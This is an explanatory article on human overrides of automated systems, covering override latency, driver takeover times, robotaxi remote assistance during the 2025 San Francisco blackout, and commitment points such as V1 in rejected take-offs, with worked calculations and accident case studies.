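# Human override of fast automated systems: delay, conflict and safe design

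## What a human override is and how it can go wrong

A human override is a person stopping, opposing or changing something that an automated system is already doing. For example, a pilot may pull against the autopilot, an exchange official may halt electronic trading, or an engineer may stop a software agent partway through a job. Engineers provide overrides because automated systems make mistakes that people can sometimes catch, and because the public is reluctant to accept a dangerous machine that nobody can stop. But the machine keeps acting while the person notices the problem and reaches for the control. An override that comes late, or interrupts the machine at a bad point in its task, can be worse than doing nothing.

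### Loops, modes and the person's place

Automatic control usually runs as a loop. A sensor measures something, a computer compares the measurement with a target and works out a correction, and a motor or valve applies it. Then the sensor measures again. A household thermostat takes minutes to complete this loop, while an autopilot completes it many times a second.

Large systems nest such loops inside one another. Wiener and Curry (1980) described this arrangement for an airliner in *Flight-Deck Automation*. The innermost loop is the yaw damper, a device that suppresses a swaying oscillation too quick for most pilots to correct by hand, so manufacturers build it in and the crew leaves it alone. The next loop is moment-to-moment steering, which either a pilot or an autopilot can do. Navigation comes next, followed by occasional decisions such as diverting to another airport. People can comfortably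 handle the outer loops, but many problems with overrides arise when a person intervenes in a loop that runs faster than human reactions.

A mode is the internal setting that determines how an automated system responds to a given input. A phone's volume button, for example, adjusts the ringtone in one mode and the music in another. In an aircraft, a pilot's actions may have different effects during "altitude capture", the brief phase in which the autopilot levels the aircraft off at a chosen height. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore says the display should clearly show altitude capture, in *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), its guidance to manufacturers on autopilots and automatic throttles. The FAA adds that showing the mode may not be enough, since busy crews have missed such changes.

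A person's role in the control loop matters as much as the loop's speed. In some systems, a person makes the corrections by hand, as a cyclist does when steering. In others, the machine makes the corrections while a supervisor watches and steps in if something looks wrong. In still others, nobody watches continuously, and a person gets involved only when the machine signals for help or somebody nearby asks for it.

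One person may have to supervise many machines at once, as with delivery robots in Seoul. Woowa Brothers, which runs the Korean food-delivery platform Baemin, began with four robots in February 2025 and now has more than 20, according to Lee (2026), in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*. The percentage refers to distance: people intervened over the other 0.8%, or about 56 of the 7,000 kilometres travelled each month. One controller used to supervise two or three robots and now supervises more than 20, according to Edaily's *배민 로봇 딜리 상용화 2년, 배달 거리 늘고 시간 줄었다* (2026). A controller who divided attention evenly among 20 robots would give each one three seconds per minute.

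Help on request also has limits. In early 2026, a Waymo robotaxi blocked an ambulance that was heading to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. Waymo has remote staff, but a local police officer got in and drove the car out of the way, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026).

### What counts as an override

The FAA defines an override narrowly, as an action the crew takes to "prevent, oppose, or alter" what an automatic flight function is doing without first switching that function off. A pilot who gets an urgent collision warning and pulls hard on the controls with the autopilot still engaged is overriding it. Disengaging the autopilot is a separate act with its own button on each control wheel, though the FAA also has rules on how hard a pilot should have to push before the autopilot disconnects by itself. This distinction matters because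 a function that a pilot opposes without disengaging keeps issuing commands.

Outside the cockpit, people use "override" more loosely, and that looser sense is more useful for comparing aircraft with robots, markets and software. From here on, an override is any action by which a person tries to prevent, oppose or alter something an automated system is doing, whether or not the system stays switched on. For example, a driver using cruise control may press the accelerator to pass a lorry. The car speeds up, then returns to its set speed when the driver releases the pedal.

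Several neighbouring words need keeping apart from it:

- Disengagement means switching an automated function off. The driver presses "cancel" and cruise control no longer acts on the car at all. People often override a machine this way, but they also disengage machines that are doing nothing wrong.
- A veto forbids an action before it starts, as when a bank asks a customer to confirm tomorrow's payment and the customer refuses.
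- An abort abandons a task already under way, whoever or whatever is performing it. A driver who pulls out to overtake, sees oncoming traffic and drops back has aborted the manoeuvre, with no automation involved.
- An emergency stop halts a machine as fast as possible regardless of what it was doing, like the red button at the foot of an escalator.

These terms can overlap. An operator who presses the emergency stop because a factory robot is swinging the wrong way has also overridden the robot.

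### A robot halfway across a road

Suppose a remote supervisor sees a delivery robot roll off the kerb into the path of a fast car and sends a command to stop. The newest Baemin robot has a top speed of 15 kilometres an hour (Ko, 2026, *Woowa Brothers unveils smarter, faster delivery robot*), or about 4.2 metres a second. If the brakes engage after one second, an optimistic assumption for someone watching 20 robots, the robot will already be just past the middle of a road seven metres wide.

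Override latency is the time from when an override becomes necessary to when it changes what the system does in the world. The time available starts at the same moment and ends when the override can no longer help. If the latency is longer than the time available, the command is useless even if the supervisor's judgement was sound.

The stop may also be harmful. The robot has 2.8 metres left to cover and would be out of the road in about two-thirds of a second if it carried on, but a stop leaves it in front of the traffic. It has passed its commitment point, after which calling off an action is impossible or worse than completing it. An override that arrives after the action has begun is a countermand, and the supervisor who sends one has to know whether the robot has passed its commitment point.

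The robot's own software may also have detected the car and be accelerating to clear the lane when the human's command to brake arrives. The wheels then receive two opposing commands at once, which is a control conflict. The result depends on how the engineers combined the commands. The robot might follow only one, or it might slow down and then lurch forward when the brake command ends. A transient is a jolt or deviation like this that occurs when control passes between person and machine.

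Once the robot has stopped, the supervisor has to work out why. It may be waiting for a release command, or it may be about to set off again as soon as its sensors show a clear road. A supervisor who guesses wrong will turn to the next robot too early. Researchers call it an automation surprise when a system does something its operator did not expect and cannot immediately explain. But operators can also stay confused about a system's state because nothing surprising alerts them. In December 1972, the crew of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 near Miami were preoccupied with a faulty landing-gear light and never noticed that the autopilot had disengaged. The aircraft spiraled slowly into the ground. Wiener and Curry also describe a Boeing 707 over the Atlantic whose autopilot disengaged just as quietly. The aircraft lost 30,000 of its 36,000 feet of altitude before the crew recovered it.

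Even a timely stop that everyone understands can be dangerous if the machine stops in the wrong place. On 15 January 2026 a train in Miami destroyed a delivery robot that had stood on the tracks for about 15 minutes, by a bystander's account in FOX 7 Austin's *Caught on camera* (2026). The robot's operator, Coco, blamed a rare hardware failure and said that human "safety pilots" monitor its robots in real time, according to Futurism's *On the Rails*. Congressman Patronis (2026) noted in a letter to federal accident investigators that no injuries were reported. This robot stopped because of a fault, but an operator's stop command would also have left it on the rails. A stop that is safe for the machine can still endanger someone else. In CityLab (2019), a doctoral student in Pittsburgh who uses a power wheelchair described how a robot sat motionless on the ramp she needed to get off a four-lane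 street, so that she was still in the road when the traffic light turned green. Neither robot had reached a safe state, meaning one in which a system can stay without further control and do no harm.

An override can cause harm before anyone uses it. Drivers who have learned that these robots stop in the road might speed up to get past before the next one does, which would make the crossing more dangerous even on days when no supervisor intervenes. This is conjecture for robots, and the serious evidence on how people behave before an expected stop comes from financial markets.

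Finally, the supervisor may be wrong. In Los Angeles in 2022, a remote operator for Serve Robotics took over a robot at an intersection, as company policy required, and stopped it at a line of police tape. Bystanders lifted the tape and seemed to wave the robot through, so the operator drove it into a crime scene, according to a TechCrunch report in the AI Incident Database. Serve told Gizmodo that its standard procedure was to reroute rather than cross barrier tape, and blamed human error. In Chicago on 24 March 2026, a Coco robot hit a glass bus shelter after its remote operator chose a path through the shelter. The company blamed that decision and poor light that hid the glass from the sensors, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026). These cases do not show that robots do better alone. On 22 March, a Serve robot had gone through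 the glass of another Chicago shelter, which the company blamed on three sensors failing at the same moment.

### Why an override does not automatically add safety

A human override can prevent accidents, but it can also cause them. The usual argument for an override treats the supervisor as a backup component and counts only the accidents prevented. For example, if a robot would have an accident on one crossing in 1,000 and the supervisor prevents nine in ten of these accidents, the calculated rate falls to one in 10,000. To include the accidents that overrides cause, let *p* be the share of crossings on which the robot would have an accident if left alone, *m* the share of those accidents that the supervisor fails to prevent, and *f* the share of the remaining crossings on which an override causes an accident. The accident rate is *p* without the override and *pm* + (1 − *p*)*f* with it,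 so the override lowers the rate only if *f* is less than *p*(1 − *m*)/(1 − *p*).

On the figures above, the override causes more accidents than it prevents once it turns more than about one in 1,100 safe crossings into an accident. If engineers make the robot ten times safer and the supervisor gets no better, the limit falls to about one in 11,000. This calculation treats all accidents as equally bad, which they aren't, but it shows that the safer the robot is, the rarer harmful interventions must be for the override to reduce accidents overall.

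The classic papers on automation largely explain why neither *m* nor *f* stays fixed. By 1980 cheap microprocessors had made it feasible to automate much of the cockpit, and Wiener and Curry argued that the question was now whether engineers should automate a function, not whether they could. Two of their cases show people acting on bad information from automatic devices. On a Swift Aire flight out of Los Angeles in 1979, a broken hose triggered the right engine's automatic "feathering" device, which turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind when an engine loses power. The right engine was sound. The device was meant to keep crews from shutting down the wrong engine, but this crew responded by shutting down the left one, which was also sound. The aircraft came down in the Pacific, and people died. At Denver in 1976, a false stall warning went off as a Texas International DC-9 was about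 to lift its nose. The crew aborted the take-off and ran off the end of the runway, injuring some passengers. Wiener and Curry thought the pilots had little choice but to believe the alarm, although both had met false ones before.

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, applied the argument to chemical plants and power stations in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that automation removes the easy parts of an operator's job and leaves the hard parts to someone now less fit to do them. Even a motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Manual skill fades without use, so a once-expert operator who takes over may make the plant oscillate around its target, as a beginner would, when something is already wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. The operator also lacks knowledge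 of the plant's current state. Operators who ran plants by hand used to arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, whereas someone who has to step in within seconds acts on minimal information.

Bainbridge had a deeper objection to human checks, which was that they give the operator an impossible task. Companies install a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more variables into account, so the operator cannot verify its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough for the task, it is hard to say which decision should stand when the operator's differs from the computer's.

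Both papers rely on selected accidents and other people's experiments, so they don't show how often interventions prevent accidents. Wiener and Curry also described a large success for human intervention. Accidents in which aircraft flew into the ground fell dramatically after 1974, when the United States required an alarm that warns crews of approaching terrain. The alarm depends on pilots acting on it, and it worked despite the false warnings they complained about. Human intervention can therefore be very effective when a machine does the monitoring and the response is simple. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review published some three decades after Bainbridge's paper, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained.

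Bainbridge thought better training could help operators handle some failures but not all. Practised responses can give operators more time in slower failures, and if the process can keep running for several minutes, an operator can work out what is happening before shutting it down. For failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning, she wanted a reliable automatic response, however expensive. She concluded that if engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the process.

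## Override latency: where the time goes

An override takes time at several stages. A person has to notice that something is wrong and decide what to do. The command then travels to the machine, where a brake, valve or program takes a moment to act on it. Even then, the machine takes time to respond. A heavy vehicle, for example, keeps moving well after its brakes engage. Better equipment can shorten some of these stages, but the person often takes longer than the equipment. When many machines need help at once, waiting for someone to become available can take even longer.

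### Braking a car from a distance

Suppose a car is driving itself at 15 metres a second (54 kilometres an hour) when an obstacle appears in its lane. The car's software fails to react, so a remote operator watching by video has to stop it. The video takes 250 milliseconds to reach the operator, and the command takes another 250 milliseconds to reach the car. The operator needs 1.5 seconds to notice the obstacle and decide to brake. The brakes take 0.1 seconds to engage, and the car then slows by 5 metres a second every second, which is firm braking but short of an emergency stop.

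| Stage | Time | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Video reaches the operator | 0.25 s | 3.75 m |
| Operator notices and decides | 1.5 s | 22.5 m |
| Command reaches the car | 0.25 s | 3.75 m |
| Brakes engage | 0.1 s | 1.5 m |
| Car slows to a stop | 3.0 s | 22.5 m |
| Total | 5.1 s | 54 m |

The override latency here is 2.1 seconds, because the command doesn't change the car's motion until the brakes engage. By then the car has travelled 31.5 metres without slowing. If its own software had detected the obstacle at once and braked, the car would have stopped in 24 metres. Real software needs time to recognise an obstacle, and each tenth of a second it takes would add 1.5 metres.

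Whether 2.1 seconds is too long depends on how far away the obstacle is. If it is 40 metres ahead, the car needs 22.5 metres to stop, so the brakes have to engage within the first 17.5 metres, or about 1.2 seconds. The operator brakes almost a second too late, and the car hits the obstacle at about 43 kilometres an hour. Even with an instantaneous network, the latency would be 1.6 seconds, and the car would still hit the obstacle at about 29 kilometres an hour.

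For a car at speed *v*, an obstacle at distance *d* and a braking rate *a*, the time available before braking must begin is *d*/*v* − *v*/(2*a*). A faster car has less time because it reaches the obstacle sooner and needs longer to stop. At half the speed, the time available in this example would rise from 1.2 seconds to 4.6, and the remote operator could stop the car well before the obstacle.

The 1.5 seconds for the operator is generous, because it assumes someone who is already watching this particular car.

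### How long drivers take to resume control

The most thorough measurements of human delay come from research on cars that drive themselves until they reach a situation they cannot handle, then ask the driver, who may be reading or watching a film, to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies, almost all of them done in driving simulators. Take-over time was measured from the request, or from the appearance of the hazard if there was no request, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. In that time the driver has to perceive the signal, understand it, choose a response and get hands and feet back to the controls.

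*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, reports 520 average times from the studies, typically one for each experimental condition. Their mean is 2.72 seconds, and they range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

Much of that range comes from how the researchers set the task. Zhang and colleagues describe one experiment in which people had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign and took 0.87 seconds on average. In another, people had a 60-second countdown before the handover, so they had no reason to hurry, and they took 19.8 seconds. An earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton found a similar pattern over shorter periods. Drivers who had 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds to take over did so in 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds respectively. Takeover time therefore depends partly on how fast people can respond and partly on how fast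 they think they need to. Zhang and colleagues wanted further research to separate the two.

To find out what else makes drivers faster or slower, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within studies, looked for correlations across studies, and combined both in one statistical model. All three methods linked faster takeovers to urgent situations and to requests that drivers could hear or feel. Drivers were slower if they were holding a device or looking at something other than the road. Age had no consistent effect. Drivers who had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment were also faster, so the average times may be too short for someone whose car has driven itself uneventfully for months and who has had no such practice that day.

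Averages also hide the slowest drivers, who are most likely to crash. Liang and colleagues note that takeover times are typically skewed, with some people needing much longer than the mean. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, made the same point about the 129 studies, noting that collisions are outliers in the distribution. Many of the experiments had only about 20 participants, so few of them would include a driver from the slowest 1%.

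Simulator results may not hold on the road, either. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers from four vehicle manufacturers, with each manufacturer's mean between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. They calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the figure from the pooled studies.

Even that faster figure would be too slow for some of the warnings that real cars give. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two vehicles in situations that their lane-keeping could not handle. On average, one left its lane 0.56 seconds after the takeover request and the other 0.47 seconds after. A driver who relied on the request would almost certainly take over too late. The paper wrongly treats 2.72 seconds as the minimum a driver needs for a safe takeover. That figure is an average of averages, and plenty of drivers need longer.

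### Touching the wheel and driving well

Researchers disagree about when a takeover is complete. Some count it as complete when the driver puts their hands back on the wheel or presses a button. Liang and colleagues prefer the first deliberate control input, which researchers usually identify by a steering movement of more than two degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10% down. They chose this definition partly because the time people need to get their hands and feet ready changes little from one situation to another. Getting ready seems to be close to a reflex, so its timing is weak evidence of whether the driver understands what is happening.

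Drivers may still drive poorly after their first deliberate input. In *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus (2024) used two simulator experiments to examine how long drivers took to settle after taking over. Speed and weaving stabilised in eight to ten seconds, while heart rate and skin conductance took longer. Adding the 2.72-second average gives a total of roughly 11 to 13 seconds from the request to steady driving, though the figures come from different experiments. At a motorway speed of 30 metres a second, the car covers more than 300 metres in that time.

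*Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* reports a simulator experiment with 30 drivers that measured their initial reaction separately from the control that followed. The experiment varied visibility, the gap to the car in front and how sharply that car changed speed. Drivers took 3.12 seconds on average to react, with a standard deviation of 0.62, and none of the three factors significantly affected this. The gap and how sharply the other car changed speed did affect how long drivers then took to bring their own car under control.

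An earlier warning helps up to a point. According to one review that Zhang and colleagues discuss, less than 7 seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver, and according to another, 10 seconds is adequate. Liang and colleagues found that results improve as the warning time rises above what the driver needs, then get worse when it becomes unnecessarily long. Drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it.

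### Experience and the moment to step in

In all of these experiments, the driver was told when to act or faced a hazard that made it obvious. A supervisor often has to judge whether the machine needs help, and experience changes that judgement. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, had 27 people supervise a simulated robot as it explored tunnels. In each of four scenarios, the robot ran into a problem the researchers had planned, such as getting stuck in a narrow passage. Participants could intervene once per scenario by marking a point on the map for the robot to drive to. Everyone watched the same recording until they intervened. The researchers then ran the simulation forward to measure how much ground the robot covered after each correction.

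The 11 novices intervened significantly earlier than the 11 intermediate and 5 experienced participants. Experienced participants gave the robot more time to free itself and, when they intervened, directed it away from the obstacle more reliably. With the novices' early corrections, the robot did not cover significantly more or less ground than it would have alone, and some corrections made it do worse. In one scenario, the robot did better by itself than with human help. Novices were still about as confident as experienced participants, rating themselves 7.0 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.8.

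A fast override can be a mistake if the machine was about to solve the problem. Waiting did little harm in these tunnels, where the planned failure usually meant a robot standing still. But an operator who waited to see whether a car would brake for an obstacle 40 metres ahead would use up the available time in little more than a second.

The evidence is thin, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge about the five experts. Their analysis also appears to treat each person's four attempts as coming from four different people, which makes the difference between the groups look more certain than it is.

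### What robotaxi companies report

Robotaxi companies employ people to help their cars from a distance. This is usually remote assistance, in which a person gives advice, such as a path around a blocked lane, while the car continues to drive itself. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies to ask how this works and how long it takes. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, collects the answers. The figures below are the times to send information one way between car and operator, and a dash means the report gives no figure.

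| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, US staff | 150 ms | – |
| Waymo, staff in the Philippines | 250 ms | – |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
| Aurora | – | – |
| Tesla | – | – |

The office of Senator Edward J. Markey warns that a delay of only 300 milliseconds can be dangerous, citing a 2019 conference paper by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues. That threshold applies to remote driving, in which a distant person steers and brakes through a video link. Markey's office acknowledges that no research or federal standard has established a dangerous delay for remote assistance, so the 300-millisecond threshold cannot be used to show that any of these companies is too slow.

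The companies' main reply was that their staff advise the vehicles and do not drive them. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora’s Responses to Request for Information*, told the senator that Aurora's driverless trucks act on a suggestion only when they can do so safely. If nobody answers, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo argued that it avoids remote driving because remote driving is far more sensitive to delay. Its cars brake and swerve by themselves, can reject advice, and resolve most of their questions before an agent answers. Zoox wrote that its robotaxis would not act on stale guidance that conflicts with what their sensors detect.

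This is a good argument about collisions. A car that brakes by itself needs 24 metres to stop in the example above, however slow its connection to the operator. But the argument depends on the car rejecting bad advice, and Markey's office points to a Waymo that passed a stopped school bus after a remote agent gave it wrong information.

Tesla is a partial exception. In rare cases its operators may drive a car directly, but they can take control only at 2 miles an hour or less and cannot exceed 10. The low speed compensates for the delay. At 10 miles an hour, the remote operator in the braking example would stop the car in about 11 metres instead of 54.

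The figures in the table also leave out most of what Markey asked about. He requested the time from a car's call for help until a person starts responding, and the time from the person's intervention until the car carries out the instruction. Most of the companies that gave numbers gave transmission times. Waymo came closest to an answer, writing that the average time from request to advice, including the agent's work, is "a matter of seconds". It did not give a worst-case time, which matters most when a car is stopped in traffic until somebody replies.

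### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes request confirmation from a remote agent before proceeding. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

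The cars' requests to human agents also worked for the first few hours of this outage. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, that some signals had failed by noon without causing its cars notable trouble. At about 5 pm requests rose far above normal and the agents fell behind, leaving some cars waiting at dark intersections for an answer. One resident told Fortune that five of them were crowding the junction outside his apartment. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it the next day.

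Waymo initially resisted publishing the number of stalled cars. At a conference with the regulator on 9 January, it mentioned a "small number of instances" of its cars obstructing first responders, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later it disclosed that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and in over 96% of these the car drove on by itself. Waymo cautions that the total includes stops for other reasons, such as ordinary congestion. The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully that day.

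The city's account is harsher. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which also speaks for the police, fire and emergency departments, lists 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, against six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them a stationary Waymo blocked a public transit vehicle, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. The fire department recorded three cases:

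- Firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm found a Waymo in the way and had to spend time moving it so that other units could get in.
- An ambulance sent out at 5:14 pm met a disabled Waymo on its route and arrived 40 minutes late.
- A Waymo blocked a fire crew on its way to a working fire near Grant Avenue. A dispatcher who tried to have the car removed was on hold at 5:45 pm and still on hold at 5:53.

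Emergency staff therefore had to wait in a separate queue. Between about 3 pm and 8 pm, dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Meanwhile, they were handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day. The mayor eventually contacted the company directly.

Waymo knew of two cases in which first responders had moved its cars, but the city documented at least four cases of moving immobilised vehicles and believes staff left many more unrecorded. SFMTA also concedes it cannot cleanly separate the harm done by stalled cars from the harm done by the blackout.

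Soon afterwards, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, considered three explanations in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The wireless link might have failed, the cars might have rejected every suggestion, or the company might have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests. Waymo's later account points to overload. At a city hearing in March, its product director Chinmay Jain said that the growing number of checks had lengthened response times, as The Voice of San Francisco reported. It is unclear whether better sorting would have helped, but Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. In a jam like that, an agent who answers requests in order of arrival may clear a car to move while the car blocking it is still waiting for an answer.

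Philip Koopman, an expert on automated-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the episode an "operational management failure" and told Fortune that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having problems. Suspending a fleet is also an override and has its own latency. Waymo decided to suspend service nearly an hour after requests surged, and the city received the most reports between 6 pm and 8 pm, after the suspension, partly because Waymo let passengers finish their trips. The company has since set up an automatic alert for surges in requests about dark signals.

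### How a queue outgrows the network delay

Waymo has not published how long each car waited, so this example combines real staffing with an invented workload. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a fleet of 3,000 vehicles and about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time. Suppose each request takes an agent 30 seconds, any agent can handle any request, and cars wait in order of arrival. The 70 agents can then answer 140 requests a minute.

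Suppose that 200 requests arrive every minute and agents answer 140. The backlog grows by 60 a minute, so after ten minutes 600 cars are waiting. A car that joins the queue then waits about four minutes and 17 seconds, roughly 500 times the half second it takes to send information both ways between a car and an agent in the Philippines.

A small change in the cars' behaviour is enough to cause this. With 3,000 vehicles, the agents can keep up as long as each car requests help no more than once every 21 minutes on average. At 200 requests a minute, each car requests help every 15 minutes on average. The fleet has also grown. In *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, Miller (2026) reported on a recall that covered almost 4,000 Waymo vehicles in June. With 4,000 cars and the same 70 agents, the limit would be one request per car every 29 minutes.

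A large pool of agents also gives little warning before it becomes overloaded. If requests arrive at random at an average of 130 a minute, just below capacity, the average wait is only about three seconds, calculated with a standard queueing formula, so a manager watching response times would see almost nothing wrong. Even if requests fell to 100 a minute after the ten-minute surge, the agents would still need 15 minutes to clear the backlog.

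The real queue in San Francisco probably grew more slowly than this one. A car that is already waiting doesn't normally send a second request, and Waymo's cars often resolve a request on their own before an agent gets to it. But Waymo certifies its agents for particular kinds of request, so fewer than 70 may have been able to answer questions about dark signals. The result also depends heavily on how long an agent spends on each request. At 20 seconds instead of 30, the same 70 people could answer 210 requests a minute, and no backlog would form.

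## The commitment point: rejected take-offs and weapons already fired

Some actions have a commitment point, after which stopping is impossible or can be more dangerous than continuing. An airliner that brakes too late on take-off can run off the end of a runway from which it could have flown safely, and most missiles cannot be recalled after launch. By contrast, a car that brakes too late to avoid an obstacle still hits it more slowly than one that never brakes.

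### When stopping becomes the worse choice

An operator should intervene only while intervening has a lower expected loss than continuing. The expected loss of each option is the sum of the harms of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. The commitment point is the moment when the two expected losses become equal.

Suppose a pilot feels a strange vibration during the take-off run. Let *q* be the probability that the aircraft cannot fly, *C* the loss if it tries and fails, and *S* the loss from stopping now. If continuing causes no loss when the aircraft can fly, the expected loss from continuing is *qC*, so the pilot should stop if *q* is greater than *S*/*C*. At walking pace, stopping only delays the departure. If a failed take-off is 10,000 times worse than a delay, the pilot should stop if *q* is above one in 10,000. Near the end of the runway, stopping means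 running off it at speed. If that is a third as bad as a failed take-off, the pilot should stop only if *q* is above one-third.

The loss from stopping rises during the take-off run because the aircraft gains speed while using up the runway it would need to slow down. For a delivery robot, the loss jumps when it rolls off the kerb into a traffic lane.

The commitment point also depends on how sure the operator is. A pilot with a vague worry reaches it early, but one who knows that the aircraft cannot fly may never reach it, since an overrun is usually better than a crash just after take-off. The brakes engage some time after the pilot decides to stop, so the pilot has to consider the loss that will apply then. This override latency means that the last useful moment to decide comes earlier.

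### The last safe speed to stop

If an aircraft accelerates at 2 metres per second squared and brakes at 3, it needs *v*²/4 metres of runway to reach a speed of *v* metres per second and another *v*²/6 metres to stop. On a 2,500-metre runway, a pilot who reacts instantly can therefore reject the take-off at speeds up to about 77.5 metres per second, or 279 kilometres an hour, and still stop before the end.

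If the brakes come on two seconds after the fault and the aircraft holds its speed until then, it travels another 2*v* metres, and the last safe speed falls to about 75 metres a second. A real aircraft keeps accelerating until the pilot closes the throttles. If this one accelerated for the full two seconds, the fault would have to appear at 73.5 metres a second or less.

Braking slightly too late has a surprisingly large effect:

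| Speed when braking begins | Time past the last safe moment | Speed at the end of the runway |
|---|---|---|
| 78 m/s | 0.3 s | 52 km/h |
| 80 m/s | 1.3 s | 114 km/h |
| 82 m/s | 2.3 s | 153 km/h |

Pilots have no time to make this calculation during the take-off run, so they get the answer beforehand, as a speed called V1. *Rejecting a Takeoff After V1…Why Does It (Still) Happen?* (van Es, 2010), a study from the Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory, describes V1 as the highest speed from which the aircraft can stop within the distance given in its flight manual, and the lowest from which it can safely continue after an engine failure. The second pilot, or a recorded voice, calls out "V1" at that speed. If the pilot flying has not begun to stop by then, the take-off continues unless the aircraft is unsafe to fly.

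V1 is therefore a deadline for acting, so a pilot who starts thinking about a fault at V1 is too late. ICAO's *Takeoff Safety*, a set of training slides, advises finishing the callout just as the aircraft reaches V1, so that nobody decides to stop after that speed.

Some airlines and manufacturers set stricter conditions for stopping as speed increases. Up to a set speed, typically 80 or 100 knots, the crew stops for any fault. Between that speed and V1, the crew stops only for an engine failure or something that affects safe handling. After V1, *Rejected Takeoff*, an article in the aviation-safety reference SKYbrary, recommends considering a stop only with strong reason to believe that the aircraft will not fly. This follows the rule above, by which the pilot needs a higher *q* to justify stopping as *S* rises. Most modern airliners also suppress some system warnings between about 80 knots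 and 1,500 feet, so that a minor fault does not lead the crew to make a dangerous stop.

### What happens when pilots stop late

Pilots reject about one take-off in 1,800, and almost 90% of rejections happen below 100 knots, where stopping is easy. Van Es examined the rare rejections begun after V1, collecting 135 accidents and serious incidents from 1980 to 2008. In 90% of them, the aircraft could not stop on the runway.

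Van Es judged that these crews were wrong to stop in 44% of cases from 1994 to 2008 and right to stop in 32%. Van Es could not classify the other 24%, so 58% of the classified decisions were wrong.

These figures do not show how dangerous a late stop is on average, because the sample contains only accidents and serious incidents. Some late stops end well, and the sample would miss most of them. At Eindhoven in 2010, a Boeing 737's nose began to lift by itself just after the V1 call. The first officer closed the throttles and the aircraft stopped 500 metres from the end of a 3,000-metre runway, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. At London Gatwick in June 2024, a first officer heard the V1 call and pulled back the thrust levers instead of moving his hand to the control column. That aircraft stopped with about 700 metres left, though its brakes caught fire. He could not explain what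 he had done, according to the account Masson quotes in *Any rejected takeoff from above V1 is a potential overrun*.

The missing cases also affect the 44%. The data leave out crews that correctly kept going, and may leave out crews that stopped late for no good reason but had plenty of runway.

Van Es made these judgements in hindsight, and most of the pilots believed at the time that they were making the right decision. At Frankfurt in March 1993, the captain of a Boeing 747 saw a pair of buzzards over the runway, then heard a loud bang. He believed the birds had damaged two engines, so he rejected the take-off at 177 knots, above V1. Only one engine had taken in a bird. The aircraft could not stop in the remaining distance, and the pilot steered it onto soft ground to avoid landing equipment. In another Frankfurt take-off, a burst tyre caused such severe vibration that the captain concluded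 the aircraft could not fly. He later said he had never felt anything like it. He rejected the take-off, and the aircraft stopped on the runway.

Both captains overestimated *q* and had little to help them estimate it. Engine instruments and a fixed rule help a crew judge an engine failure. Van Es found no comparable guidance on which noises and vibrations make an aircraft unsafe to fly, and problems other than engine failure prompted 82% of the late rejections after 1993. But pilots cannot simply ignore such signs. OPSGROUP, an organisation for flight crews and operators, contrasts a Learjet that overran in South Carolina in 2008, after a tyre failure, with an MD-83 in 2017 whose crew was right to reject after V1. The MD-83 could not have taken off because its elevator, the tail surface that raises the nose, was jammed.

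Slow reactions cause some late stops. In 11% of the cases after 1993, the crew decided before V1 to stop but did not begin until after it. Van Es cites a 1970 Qantas simulator study in which pilots did not know that an engine would fail just before V1. Someone called out the failure within two seconds in 86% of the trials, but in 35% the pilot took at least another two seconds to react to the call. At typical rates of acceleration, a three-second delay adds 9 to 18 knots. In another simulator study, experienced airline pilots reacted faster as speed increased, then slower again as they approached V1, so they seem to have hesitated when a delay was most harmful.

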